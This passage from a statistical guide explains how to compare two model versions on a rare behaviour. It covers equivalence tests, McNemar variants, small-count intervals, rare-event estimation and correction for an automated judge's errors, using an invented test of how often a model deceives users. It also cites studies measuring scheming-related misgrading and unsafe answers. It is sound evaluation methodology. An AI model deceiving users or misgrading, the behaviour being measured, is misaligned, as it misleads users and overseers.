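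Comparing an estimated effect with its own minimum detectable effect can also amount to calculating observed power. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions, counts a result as underpowered if the minimum detectable effect is larger than the reported effect. When the minimum is 2.8 standard errors, this is the same as checking whether the p-value is above about 0.005. *JudgeSense* is still right to warn that a small estimate from an imprecise comparison isn't evidence that the true effect is small.

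### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

In equivalence testing, the evaluator first sets a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. The usual procedure, *two one-sided tests*, checks whether the difference could be as low as minus the margin and whether it could be as high as plus the margin. If the data reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the evaluator can treat the versions as equivalent for practical purposes.

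With a margin of 2 points for the deception test, the observed −1.0 is 3.1 standard errors below +2. This is well above the 1.645 needed for a one-sided test, so we can reject a rise of 2 points or more. But −1.0 is only 1.04 standard errors above −2, so a fall of 2 points or more remains possible, and we can't conclude that the two versions are equivalent within this margin.

An evaluator can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end. Here the 90% interval is −2.6 to +0.6, which extends past the lower margin. The equivalence bound, the smallest margin the result could have met, is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or 2.6 points here.

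The equivalence bound is close to the minimum detectable difference of 2.7 points only by coincidence. If the judge had flagged both versions equally often and the standard error were the same, the bound would be 1.6 points, but the minimum detectable difference would still be 2.7.

Lakens combines the equivalence test with the ordinary test against zero, which gives four possible outcomes. The deception test is an example of one outcome, and the other rows of the table are invented variations with a margin of 2 points and the same churn.

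| Observed difference | Prompts | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 500 | −2.9 to +0.9 | −2.6 to +0.6 | Undetermined |
| −0.2 | 2,000 | −1.1 to +0.7 | −1.0 to +0.6 | Equivalent, and no difference detected |
| −1.0 | 2,000 | −1.9 to −0.1 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Different from zero, but equivalent |
| −2.5 | 500 | −4.4 to −0.6 | −4.1 to −0.9 | Different from zero, and equivalence not shown |

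A difference can be statistically significant and still negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared the two languages on 900 paired puzzles per model. The difference was significant under McNemar's test for 4 of 12 models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

Showing equivalence within a margin usually takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of that size. If the two versions perform equally well overall and churn stays at 4.6%, about 3,900 prompts are needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point, compared with 3,600 to detect a 1-point difference. With 500 prompts, no result could show equivalence within a margin smaller than 1.6 points unless churn was lower.

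A safety team may only need to know that the new version isn't noticeably worse. This is a question of *non-inferiority*, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses to compare methods and distinguishes from equivalence. For non-inferiority, only the unfavourable end of the 95% interval has to be inside the margin. In the deception test that end is +0.9, so a team that had set a margin of 1 point in advance could conclude that the new version does not deceive users noticeably more often, but not that the versions are equivalent.

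### Choosing the margin

Ideally, the margin is based on the consequences of a difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre scale. The smallest difference that counts is 9 millimetres, because at that point patients start to describe themselves as "slightly better" instead of "equal". For deception, a team could work out how many extra deceptive replies a given rise in the deception rate would cause in a week of normal use and decide how many it would accept.

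A margin can also come from an existing tolerance. The 10 points in *NOLLI* match the tolerance that the benchmark already used for its difficulty bands. Another source is an earlier study. Lakens describes an experiment in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgments, and a replication that found no significant effect. The replication's margin was the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which was 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. The observed difference was 0.03 points, and the equivalence test rejected effects beyond the margin. Any effect was therefore too small for the original study to have detected reliably, though it could still be large enough to matter.

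If there is no better basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can detect. For the deception test, that would be nearly 3 percentage points. Such a margin is hard to defend when the base rate is 4%, because a rise to almost 7% would count as negligible.

Whatever its basis, the margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Someone who already knows that the 90% interval is −2.6 to +0.6 can guarantee a finding of equivalence by choosing a margin of 3 points, so the finding proves little. *JudgeSense* treats changes below 0.02 in its score as unimportant, but discloses that this threshold was set after the results for the first judge were known.

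An evaluator who didn't fix a margin can report the equivalence bound, which is the tightest margin the data support, and leave the decision to the reader. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this because it has the opposite problem to the deception test. It has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. The study computes the bound with the same clustered bootstrap it uses for its other intervals.

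Although such a bound comes from the data, it is valid if the evaluator chose the 90% level in advance. The true difference will then exceed the reported bound in at most 5% of repeated tests, provided the assumptions behind the interval hold. This guarantee is lost if the evaluator also chooses the level after seeing the data. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops bounds that hold across all levels at once, using a different measure of evidence, the e-value. The evaluator should report the interval next to the bound, because the bound alone does not show the direction of the uncertainty. In the deception test, the bound is 2.6 points because deception may have fallen by that much, while the 90% interval extends only 0.6 points in the direction of more deception.

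### More answers or more prompts

If a result is undetermined, the evaluator can ask each version the same prompts again or write new ones. In a paper from December 2025 that he later revised, Wang measured how much repeated answers help. He compared every pair of models on many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers, and split the variance of the paired difference into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[B-A]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[B-A]\big]}_{\text{question noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[B-A]\big]}_{\text{run-to-run noise}}.$$

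$A$ and $B$ are the two models' scores, $x$ is the prompt and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the answers. In Miller's formula, $\omega^2$ is the question noise and the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the run-to-run noise. Averaging $K$ answers per prompt divides the $\sigma^2$ terms by $K$ and leaves $\omega^2$ unchanged.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with 1,000 answers to each, the standard error from run-to-run noise was about twice that from question noise. Wang suggests that run-to-run noise usually dominates paired comparisons because the same questions tend to be hard for different language models, so pairing cancels most of the differences in difficulty.

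The total noise was predictable because, for most pairs of models, the standard error of the paired difference was close to that of one model's score. In the deception test, the standard error is 0.96 points for the difference and 0.88 and 0.76 for the two versions, so either version's standard error is a reasonable first guess but somewhat too low.

Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to illustrate the gain from averaging for models that solve about half of the problems. His threshold for significance is an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. The last column converts this threshold to the minimum detectable difference.

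| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11–12 | about 15 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 | about 11 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 | about 11 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 | about 3–6 |

Pairing removes much of the question noise and averaging removes run-to-run noise, so either one alone leaves a large source of error in place.

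The effect was larger for two closely related models. Wang followed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and scored them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One run scored higher throughout, but an unpaired bootstrap often reversed the order. The paired bootstrap gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. When Wang averaged each run's scores over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. This roughly matches what we should expect, because the standard error from question noise was only about a sixth of that from run-to-run noise, so averaging five scores should cut the total by a little more than half. The averaged result compares two stretches of training, because each run's five scores came from five slightly different models.

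The benefit of repeated answers in the deception test depends on what causes the churn, which we can't determine from one reply per prompt. The table gives the minimum detectable difference in points under three assumptions. The last two columns use the same number of replies.

| Share of the variance that is run-to-run noise | 500 prompts, 1 reply per version | 500 prompts, 10 replies per version | 5,000 prompts, 1 reply per version |
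|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

New prompts reduce both kinds of noise, so for the same number of replies they work at least as well as repeated answers, and often better. Repeated answers are worthwhile when good prompts are scarce or expensive to write and most of the noise is run-to-run. They also suit an evaluator who cares only about these 500 prompts. For other evaluators, repeating answers does not remove question noise. In the "half" row, even unlimited replies to the same prompts would lower the minimum detectable difference only to 1.9 points.

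An evaluator can estimate how much of the noise comes from the questions and how much from run-to-run variation by running a pilot with several answers per question. The variance of the averaged differences still includes some run-to-run noise, which the evaluator has to subtract. When Wang tested this on MATH500 with five answers per question, uncorrected estimates of question noise were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

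Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is a poor substitute for averaging several answers to each question. In Miller's example, a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, which removes run-to-run noise but raises question noise from 1/12 to 1/4. The total noise for a single answer stays at 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

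Wang studied only tests that score correctness and did not adjust for clusters, so a team testing for deception should measure its own split. He also points out that, with enough answers per question, a model that is right 61% of the time on every question will differ significantly from one that is right 60%. Averaging over more answers makes small differences easier to detect, but the evaluator still needs a margin to decide whether they matter.

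## When the behaviour is rare

A difference between two versions can only come from discordant examples, where exactly one version is flagged, and a rare behaviour produces few of them. A test can't have more discordant examples than flags. The invented deception test has 35 flags and 23 discordant examples from 500 prompts. If the behaviour appeared in 0.1% of replies, 5,000 prompts would produce about five flags per version and at most about ten discordant examples, which is less evidence than the deception test provides.

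Adding prompts on which neither version is flagged doesn't change McNemar's p-value. The extra prompts do narrow the interval in percentage points, but only because they lower the measured rate of the behaviour.

Suppose the rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, as in Kaplan's imagined example. If the two versions' flags are unrelated, the expected churn is 1.29%, and the sample-size formula from the previous section gives 7.85 × 0.0129 / 0.005², or about 4,000 prompts. About 36 of these would be flagged only for the new version and 16 only for the old. If both rates were ten times lower, the test would still need about 52 discordant examples, but finding them would take about 41,000 prompts. Overlap between the flags reduces the number of prompts needed. If every prompt flagged for the old version were also flagged for the new one, about 1,600 prompts would be enough, although the formula is rough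 when the expected number of discordant examples is only eight.

### How the bootstrap fails

With no discordant examples, the bootstrap interval has zero width, which is easy to spot. A misleading interval is harder to notice when there are a few flags. Suppose the judge flags the old version on four of the 500 prompts and the new version on none. The difference is −0.8 points, and the percentile interval runs from about −1.6 to −0.2, which excludes zero. No redraw can favour the old version, because the sample contains no prompt on which only the new version was flagged. A redraw gives a difference of zero only if it misses all four discordant prompts, which happens with probability 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or 1.8%. Since this is below 2.5%, the upper end of the interval stays below zero. With three discordant prompts the probability would be 4.9%, and the interval would include zero.

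Four discordant examples on the same side are weak evidence, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

### The exact McNemar test and its critics

The exact McNemar test does this calculation for any split. With $b$ examples flagged only for the new version, $c$ only for the old, and $m = b + c$,

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{m}{k}\frac{1}{2^m},$$

with a maximum of 1. For the deception test, $m$ is 23 and the sum runs from 0 to 9. It covers 1,698,160 of the 8,388,608 possible patterns, or 20.2%, and doubling this gives p = 0.40. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would therefore occur in 40% of tests with 23 discordant examples if the versions did not differ.

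With four discordant examples, all on one side, the exact test gives p = 0.125. Five give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so the test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six. A user of Chandrahas's library could therefore see p = 0.125 next to a bootstrap interval that excludes zero, in which case the p-value is the better guide.

Some statisticians consider the exact test too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test give a false alarm at the 5% level, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7% and was often below 2.5%. They advise against ever using it and prefer the *mid-p* test. When the two counts are unequal, the mid-p value is the exact two-sided p-value minus the probability of the observed split. The mid-p test's false-alarm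 rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. The ordinary chi-squared form, without a continuity correction, exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%.

| Discordant examples (old only, new only) | Exact p | Mid-p | Chi-squared p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 9 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 4, 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5, 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6, 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

The disagreement is about whether to limit the false-alarm rate for each number of discordant examples or only on average. The exact test keeps the rate within its limit for any number. The chi-squared test gives a false alarm one time in eight when there are exactly four discordant examples, but never when there are three or fewer. If identical versions produce four discordant examples on average, with the number varying by chance, the overall false-alarm rate is about 4% for the chi-squared test, 1.7% for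 mid-p and 0.5% for the exact test. Mid-p is therefore a reasonable default for rare behaviours. The exact test suits a team that wants the stricter guarantee and accepts missing more real changes. The evaluator should choose the test before seeing the split, because with four or five discordant examples the choice can determine the result.

### Intervals for a handful of discordant examples

McNemar's test does not give an interval for the difference. According to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Confidence interval for paired binomial proportions*, the usual formula gives an interval that is too narrow when the difference is close to zero. Better intervals take little more work.

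Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, tests every possible true difference $\delta$ and keeps those that the data don't reject. The ordinary formula estimates the standard error once, from the observed counts. Tango's *score interval* estimates it afresh for each $\delta$, as it would be if $\delta$ were true. The interval contains every $\delta$ for which

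$$\left|\frac{b-c-n\delta}{\sqrt{n\,(2\hat q+\delta(1-\delta))}}\right| \le 1.96.$$

Here $\hat q$ is the estimated probability, given $\delta$, that an example is flagged only for the old version. It equals $(\sqrt{B^2-4AC}-B)/2A$, with $A=2n$, $B=(2n-b+c)\delta-b-c$ and $C=-c\,\delta(1-\delta)$. A program can find the two ends of the interval by trying values of $\delta$. If there are no discordant examples, the interval is $\pm z^2/(n+z^2)$. With $z=1.96$ and 500 prompts, that is ±0.76 percentage points.

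Newcombe's method needs no search. It starts from a separate Wilson interval for each version, from $l$ to $u$ around the observed rate $p$, and combines them using the correlation $r$ between the two versions' flags. The lower end for the difference $d$ is

$$d-\sqrt{(p_{\text{new}}-l_{\text{new}})^2-2r(p_{\text{new}}-l_{\text{new}})(u_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{old}})+(u_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{old}})^2}.$$

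For the upper end, the method adds the square root instead and uses the distances $u_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}-l_{\text{old}}$. If one version has no flags, $r$ is undefined and the method sets it to zero. *Paired contrasts*, from the documentation for the statistical software ratesci, recommends a small correction to $r$ that Newcombe also introduced. The figures below include this correction.

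A Bayesian interval treats the four cells of the table as four unknown probabilities. A *Dirichlet prior* with a 1 for each cell amounts to adding one imaginary example to each cell before looking at the data. Bowyer and colleagues use this prior for a table of a classifier's correct and incorrect decisions, and it works the same way here:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw four probabilities from Dirichlet(6+1, 14+1, 9+1, 471+1)
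    store P(new only) - P(old only)

interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored differences
```

The table compares the methods on the deception test and on the two sparser results, in percentage points.

| Method | 14 old only, 9 new only | 4 old only, 0 new only | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | −2.8 to +0.8 | −1.6 to −0.2 | 0 to 0 |
| Tango | −3.1 to +0.9 | −2.0 to −0.03 | −0.76 to +0.76 |
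| Newcombe | −3.1 to +1.0 | −2.0 to +0.1 | −0.76 to +0.76 |
| Bayesian | −3.0 to +0.9 | −1.9 to +0.04 | −0.59 to +0.59 |

With 23 discordant examples, the choice of method hardly matters. With four, Tango's interval just excludes zero, because at zero his test is the same as the chi-squared McNemar test. The other two alternatives just include zero. An evaluator shouldn't base a conclusion on such small differences between methods. All three alternatives show that the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to a fall of about 2 points.

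Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2014), in *Recommended tests and confidence intervals for paired binomial proportions*, reviewed 24 methods and recommended Tango's score interval and two simpler ones with explicit formulas. Newcombe's, one of the simpler two, is convenient when the evaluator has only a spreadsheet. Tango's suits an evaluator who also reports the chi-squared test, because the interval excludes zero exactly when the test finds a significant difference. In Tango's simulations, his interval was too wide when one kind of discordant example never occurred, which is a safer error than the bootstrap's.

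The Bayesian method also gives the probability that the new version's rate is lower, which is about 85% for the deception test and 97% for four flags against zero. When there is little data, these figures depend on the prior. Adding half an imaginary example to each cell, instead of a whole one, raises the 97% to 98.5%, and the interval then excludes zero. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian interval for so few flags should also show the result under a second prior.

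### What zero flags can rule out

If a model shows a behaviour with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent prompts, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about $3/n$, known as the *rule of three*. If the behaviour never appears in 500 prompts, its rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about $3.7/n$, or 0.7% in this example.

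The rule of three helps interpret studies that report no cases of a behaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of training against scheming that reported no misgrading by one model in 2,800 attempts. The rule gives an upper limit of about 0.11% for the misgrading rate. A rate at that limit could still matter in a widely used product. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, a 2026 paper discussed below, points out that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may occur thousands of times a day.

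When neither version fails during a test, the results give little evidence about which is better. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A reply counted as a failure if its code used a plain equality test. Two thousand replies from each model typically contained no failures, which put an upper limit on each model's failure rate but could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. Direct sampling took a few hundred thousand replies in total to show that it had.

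The rule can also give an upper bound on the size of a change. If 500 prompts produce no discordant examples, the churn is probably below 0.6%. The difference can't be larger than the churn, so it is below 0.6 points in either direction. Both uses require independent prompts and a judge that doesn't miss the behaviour.

### Points and proportions

The fall from 4% to 3% in the deception test is one percentage point, or a quarter of the old rate. A developer can use the *absolute* difference to estimate the change in the number of deceptive replies, here about 10 fewer per thousand prompts of this kind. The *relative* difference makes changes at low rates easier to see. A rise from 0.4% to 0.9% is only half a point, but it makes the behaviour more than twice as common.

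A relative difference needs its own interval. For the ratio of the new rate to the old, a standard approximation works on the logarithm:

$$SE(\ln \text{ratio})=\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{x_{\text{new}}\,x_{\text{old}}}},$$

where $x$ is the number of flags for each version. In the deception test the ratio is 0.75 and the standard error is √(23/300), or 0.28. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.44 to 1.29. The data therefore fit anything from a fall of 56% to a rise of 29%, and "a quarter less deception" would be a misleading headline.

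As a behaviour becomes rarer, the ratio of the two versions' rates becomes unstable sooner than the difference in percentage points. If a 500-prompt test had two flagged replies from the old version and five from the new, all on different prompts, the ratio would be 2.5, with a rough interval of 0.5 to 13. If the old version had no flagged replies, the ratio would be undefined. Reporting both measures with their intervals lets readers see that the rate may have doubled even though the change in points is tiny, and that the large ratio comes from only seven replies.

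### Getting more out of the test

**Repeated answers** to the same prompts are the simplest remedy when more prompts are hard to find. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 safety prompts to Gemma 3n E4B, a small model, first with five answers per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. The rate of unsafe answers was 0.63% both times, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer 1% of the time has a 95% chance of getting none in five attempts and a 22% chance of getting none in 150.

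The extra answers cost 30 times as much and barely changed the estimated rate, so they were mainly useful for locating failures. In a comparison of two versions, they would not reduce question noise. Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a program to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. Retesting the 10% of prompts it ranked most likely to fail found 19% of Gemma's hidden failures and 25% of those of a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with about 10% if the prompts had been picked at random. This saves money in a search for failures, but the failure rate among the selected prompts does not estimate the rate for the whole set.

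**Enriched prompt sets** contain more of the prompts likely to elicit the behaviour. Suppose 10% of the prompts in the population put strong pressure on a model to deceive, and the evaluator draws 250 of these and 250 others. A plain average would give the strong-pressure prompts five times their proper weight. The correct estimate is

$$\hat d = 0.1\,\bar d_{\text{strong}} + 0.9\,\bar d_{\text{other}}, \qquad SE^2 = 0.1^2\,SE^2_{\text{strong}} + 0.9^2\,SE^2_{\text{other}}.$$

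Whether this helps depends on how well the selection picks out prompts with high churn. With overall churn at 4.6%, as in the deception test, if churn is 37% among the strong-pressure prompts and 1% among the others, the standard error falls from 0.96 to about 0.69 points. Nearly doubling the number of ordinary prompts would have the same effect. But if churn among the strong-pressure prompts is only 2.5 times the average, the standard error rises to about 1.1 points, because each discordant example among the other prompts now moves the result by 0.36 points instead of 0.2, and most discordant examples in the population are among those other prompts.

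*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a more general form of reweighting called importance sampling. The method repeatedly adjusts the sampling towards failure-prone cases, then weights each result to correct for the adjustment. The estimate is unbiased only if every case that can fail has some chance of being drawn, so the method also includes cases from the original distribution.

Selecting prompts because the old version failed on them causes a more serious bias. In the deception test, the old version was flagged on 20 prompts, and the new version was flagged on 6 of those. An evaluator who kept only these 20 would report a fall from 100% to 30%. But if the old version were run again, it would probably also be flagged on fewer than 20 of them, because some of the original flags were due to chance. The selection also leaves out all 9 prompts on which only the new version was flagged.

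Replacing the old replies with new ones from both versions removes the first problem but not the second, because the test would still lack prompts on which only the new version tends to fail. It is safer to select prompts by their features or by a third model's failures, and to include a random sample of the rest.

**Graded scores** use information that a yes-or-no flag discards. A judge could rate how misleading each reply is from 0 to 10, so many more prompts would contribute a non-zero difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a prompt elicits the behaviour. It estimates this by sampling many answers or by computing the probability the model assigns to one specific harmful answer. The second method needs only a single pass through the model, but the paper acknowledges that the result may not match how often the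 model gives useful harmful answers in practice.

A change in the average graded score may not reflect a change in the behaviour. If the new version's harmless replies become slightly vaguer, the average could rise even though the model deceives no more often. The average could also fall while the risk rises. Jones and colleagues find that the risk often comes mainly from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a new version could become safer on most prompts but more dangerous on those few. The evaluator should therefore check that the graded score tracks the flagged behaviour, and keep the flag rate as a second result.

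### Estimating very low rates

If a failure has a probability of one in 100,000, an evaluator needs 100,000 ordinary replies to expect to see it once, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes. Researchers have recently proposed several ways to avoid sampling so many replies, though *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage. That paper's method samples from the original model but devotes more of the budget to partly written replies that look informative about the rare event.

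Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, makes the failure common, measures it there and extrapolates back. It needs the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). From these it builds a family of artificial models:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{tuned}}) + \text{constant}.$$

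This is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = -1$. Positive values move the model in the opposite direction to fine-tuning, which should make a failure that fine-tuning suppressed more frequent. The method picks $\alpha$ without labelled replies, then labels about 1,000 replies at that setting. The failures among them give the failure rate and an estimate of how fast it changes with $\alpha$. These are enough to extrapolate to the original and fine-tuned models.

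In 37 of 41 tests, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. It needs far less sampling than direct estimation, but an estimate that may be off by a factor of three can't confirm a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. ALE also requires full access to both models' probabilities, and it is designed for failures that fine-tuning made rarer, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones.

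*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a defined distribution lead to severe behaviour in models available only through an online interface. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were feasible, but the paper does not claim proven accuracy for rates too low to sample directly. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are coarser, and when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. For a moderate change in a rate near 1%, running both versions on several thousand prompts is still more dependable.

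## How errors of the automated judge change the difference

The rates of 4.0% and 3.0% are how often the judge flagged deception, so the difference between them is the change in flags rather than the change in deception. How much the two differ depends mainly on whether the judge makes the same mistakes with both versions.

### From flags to deceptive replies

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Its *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of deceptive replies that it flags, and its *false positive rate*, $f$, is the share of clean replies that it flags wrongly. If a version deceives the user in a share $\theta$ of its replies, the judge flags $s\theta$ of all replies correctly and $f(1-\theta)$ wrongly. The observed rate is therefore

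$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + J\theta, \qquad \text{where } J = s - f.$$

$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are independent of the truth.

Suppose the judge in the invented deception test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, so that $J$ is 0.78. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a true rate of (4.0 − 2.0)/0.78, or 2.6%, for the old version and 1.3% for the new one. In rounded numbers of replies, this means:

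| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 20 | 15 |
| Correct flags | 10 | 5 |
| False flags | 10 | 10 |
| Deceptive replies missed | 3 | 1 |
| True deception rate | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Even a 2% false positive rate makes half of the flags on the old version's replies false, because its clean replies outnumber its deceptive ones by 38 to 1. For the new version, two thirds of the flags are false.

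The problem gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate what share of views on Pinterest goes to content that breaks the site's rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% would give an estimate of 0.19%, nearly double the true share. Missing one violation in ten lowers the estimate by only a tenth, so for rare content they tune their labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives. They studied posted content, but the same arithmetic applies to a model's replies.

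### Equal errors shrink the difference

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both versions, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = J\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The false positive rate cancels in the difference, but $J$ remains. The observed difference of −1.0 point therefore corresponds to a true difference of −1.0/0.78, or −1.3 points. Dividing both ends of the interval by $J$ also widens it from [−2.9, +0.9] to about [−3.7, +1.1]. This doesn't yet include any uncertainty about the judge.

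Dividing by a positive number can't move either end of the interval across zero, so a test of "no difference" gives the same result, but other conclusions can change. In terms of true deception, the minimum detectable difference rises from 2.7 to 3.4 points and the equivalence bound from 2.6 to 3.3. The new version also no longer passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, because the unfavourable end of the interval moves from +0.9 to +1.1.

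Equal errors also pull relative differences towards "no change". Going by the flags, the new version deceives about three quarters as often as the old one, but the estimate based on the corrected rates is half as often. Different judges can therefore agree on the direction of a difference and disagree about its size. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to score 21,708 replies from nine models that can read images. Under both judges, the Chinese models more often described politically sensitive subjects in terms that favour the Chinese government. The estimated gap ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 times, depending on the judge.

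Yang and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes lower their measured rates but don't distort their odds ratios. The odds are the number of flagged replies divided by the number of unflagged ones, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. The argument is roughly right for a rare behaviour if the judge misses cases but almost never flags a reply wrongly. False flags can distort the odds ratio, and in the deception test they move it from 0.49 to 0.74.

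### Unequal errors create a difference

When the judge's errors differ between the versions, two more terms appear:

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = J_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}) + (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})(1-\theta_{\text{new}}) + (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose both versions deceive the user in 2.6% of replies, and the judge has a false positive rate of 2% with the old version and 1% with the new one. The expected flag rates are then 4.0% and 3.0%, so the whole observed gap would appear with no change in behaviour.

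Such a shift can have an ordinary cause. For example, the judge might tend to misclassify confident summaries as claims about checks that never took place, and the new version might write fewer confident summaries.

For a rare behaviour, the false positive rate $f$ affects the difference far more than the sensitivity does, because it applies to nearly every reply. At a true rate of 2.6%, a fall in $f$ of 1 point moves the difference by almost 1 point, while a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% moves it by only half a point.

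Using more prompts narrows the interval without reducing this bias. With 5,000 prompts and the same churn, the interval around −1.0 would run from about −1.6 to −0.4. Because this interval excludes zero, an evaluator would report a significant improvement that came entirely from the judge's errors.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

The evaluator rarely knows $s$ and $f$ and has to estimate them from a *calibration set*, a set of replies that both the judge and people have labelled. The formula used above,

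$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f},$$

is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which its inventors published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs human-confirmed clean replies to estimate $f$ and human-confirmed deceptive ones to estimate $s$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and combine the uncertainty from the test with that from the labels. With $m_0$ clean and $m_1$ deceptive replies in the calibration set, the standard error is approximately

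$$SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}.$$

The interval calculation also adjusts the counts slightly, for example by adding one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to each group of calibration replies. This helps when the groups are small.

With 200 clean and 50 deceptive labelled replies, the old version's corrected rate of 2.6% has a standard error of 1.7 points. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about $f$, and almost none comes from the 50 deceptive replies. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot of about ten replies of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. With the error rates assumed here, that means about 13 clean replies for every deceptive one.

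An evaluator can collect calibration replies outside the test, wherever deceptive ones are easier to find. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased even when the calibration set has a different mix of deceptive and clean replies than the test. This requires the judge to flag the same share of deceptive replies in both sets, and the same share of clean replies in both sets.

If the old version's labels are used to correct both versions' scores, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by $J$. With the 250 labels above, uncertainty about $J$ hardly matters and the interval stays at −3.7 to +1.1. If each version has its own 250 labels, the interval is about −5.5 to +2.9. Sharing the labels makes the result look much more precise because it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both versions, which the labels should be used to test.

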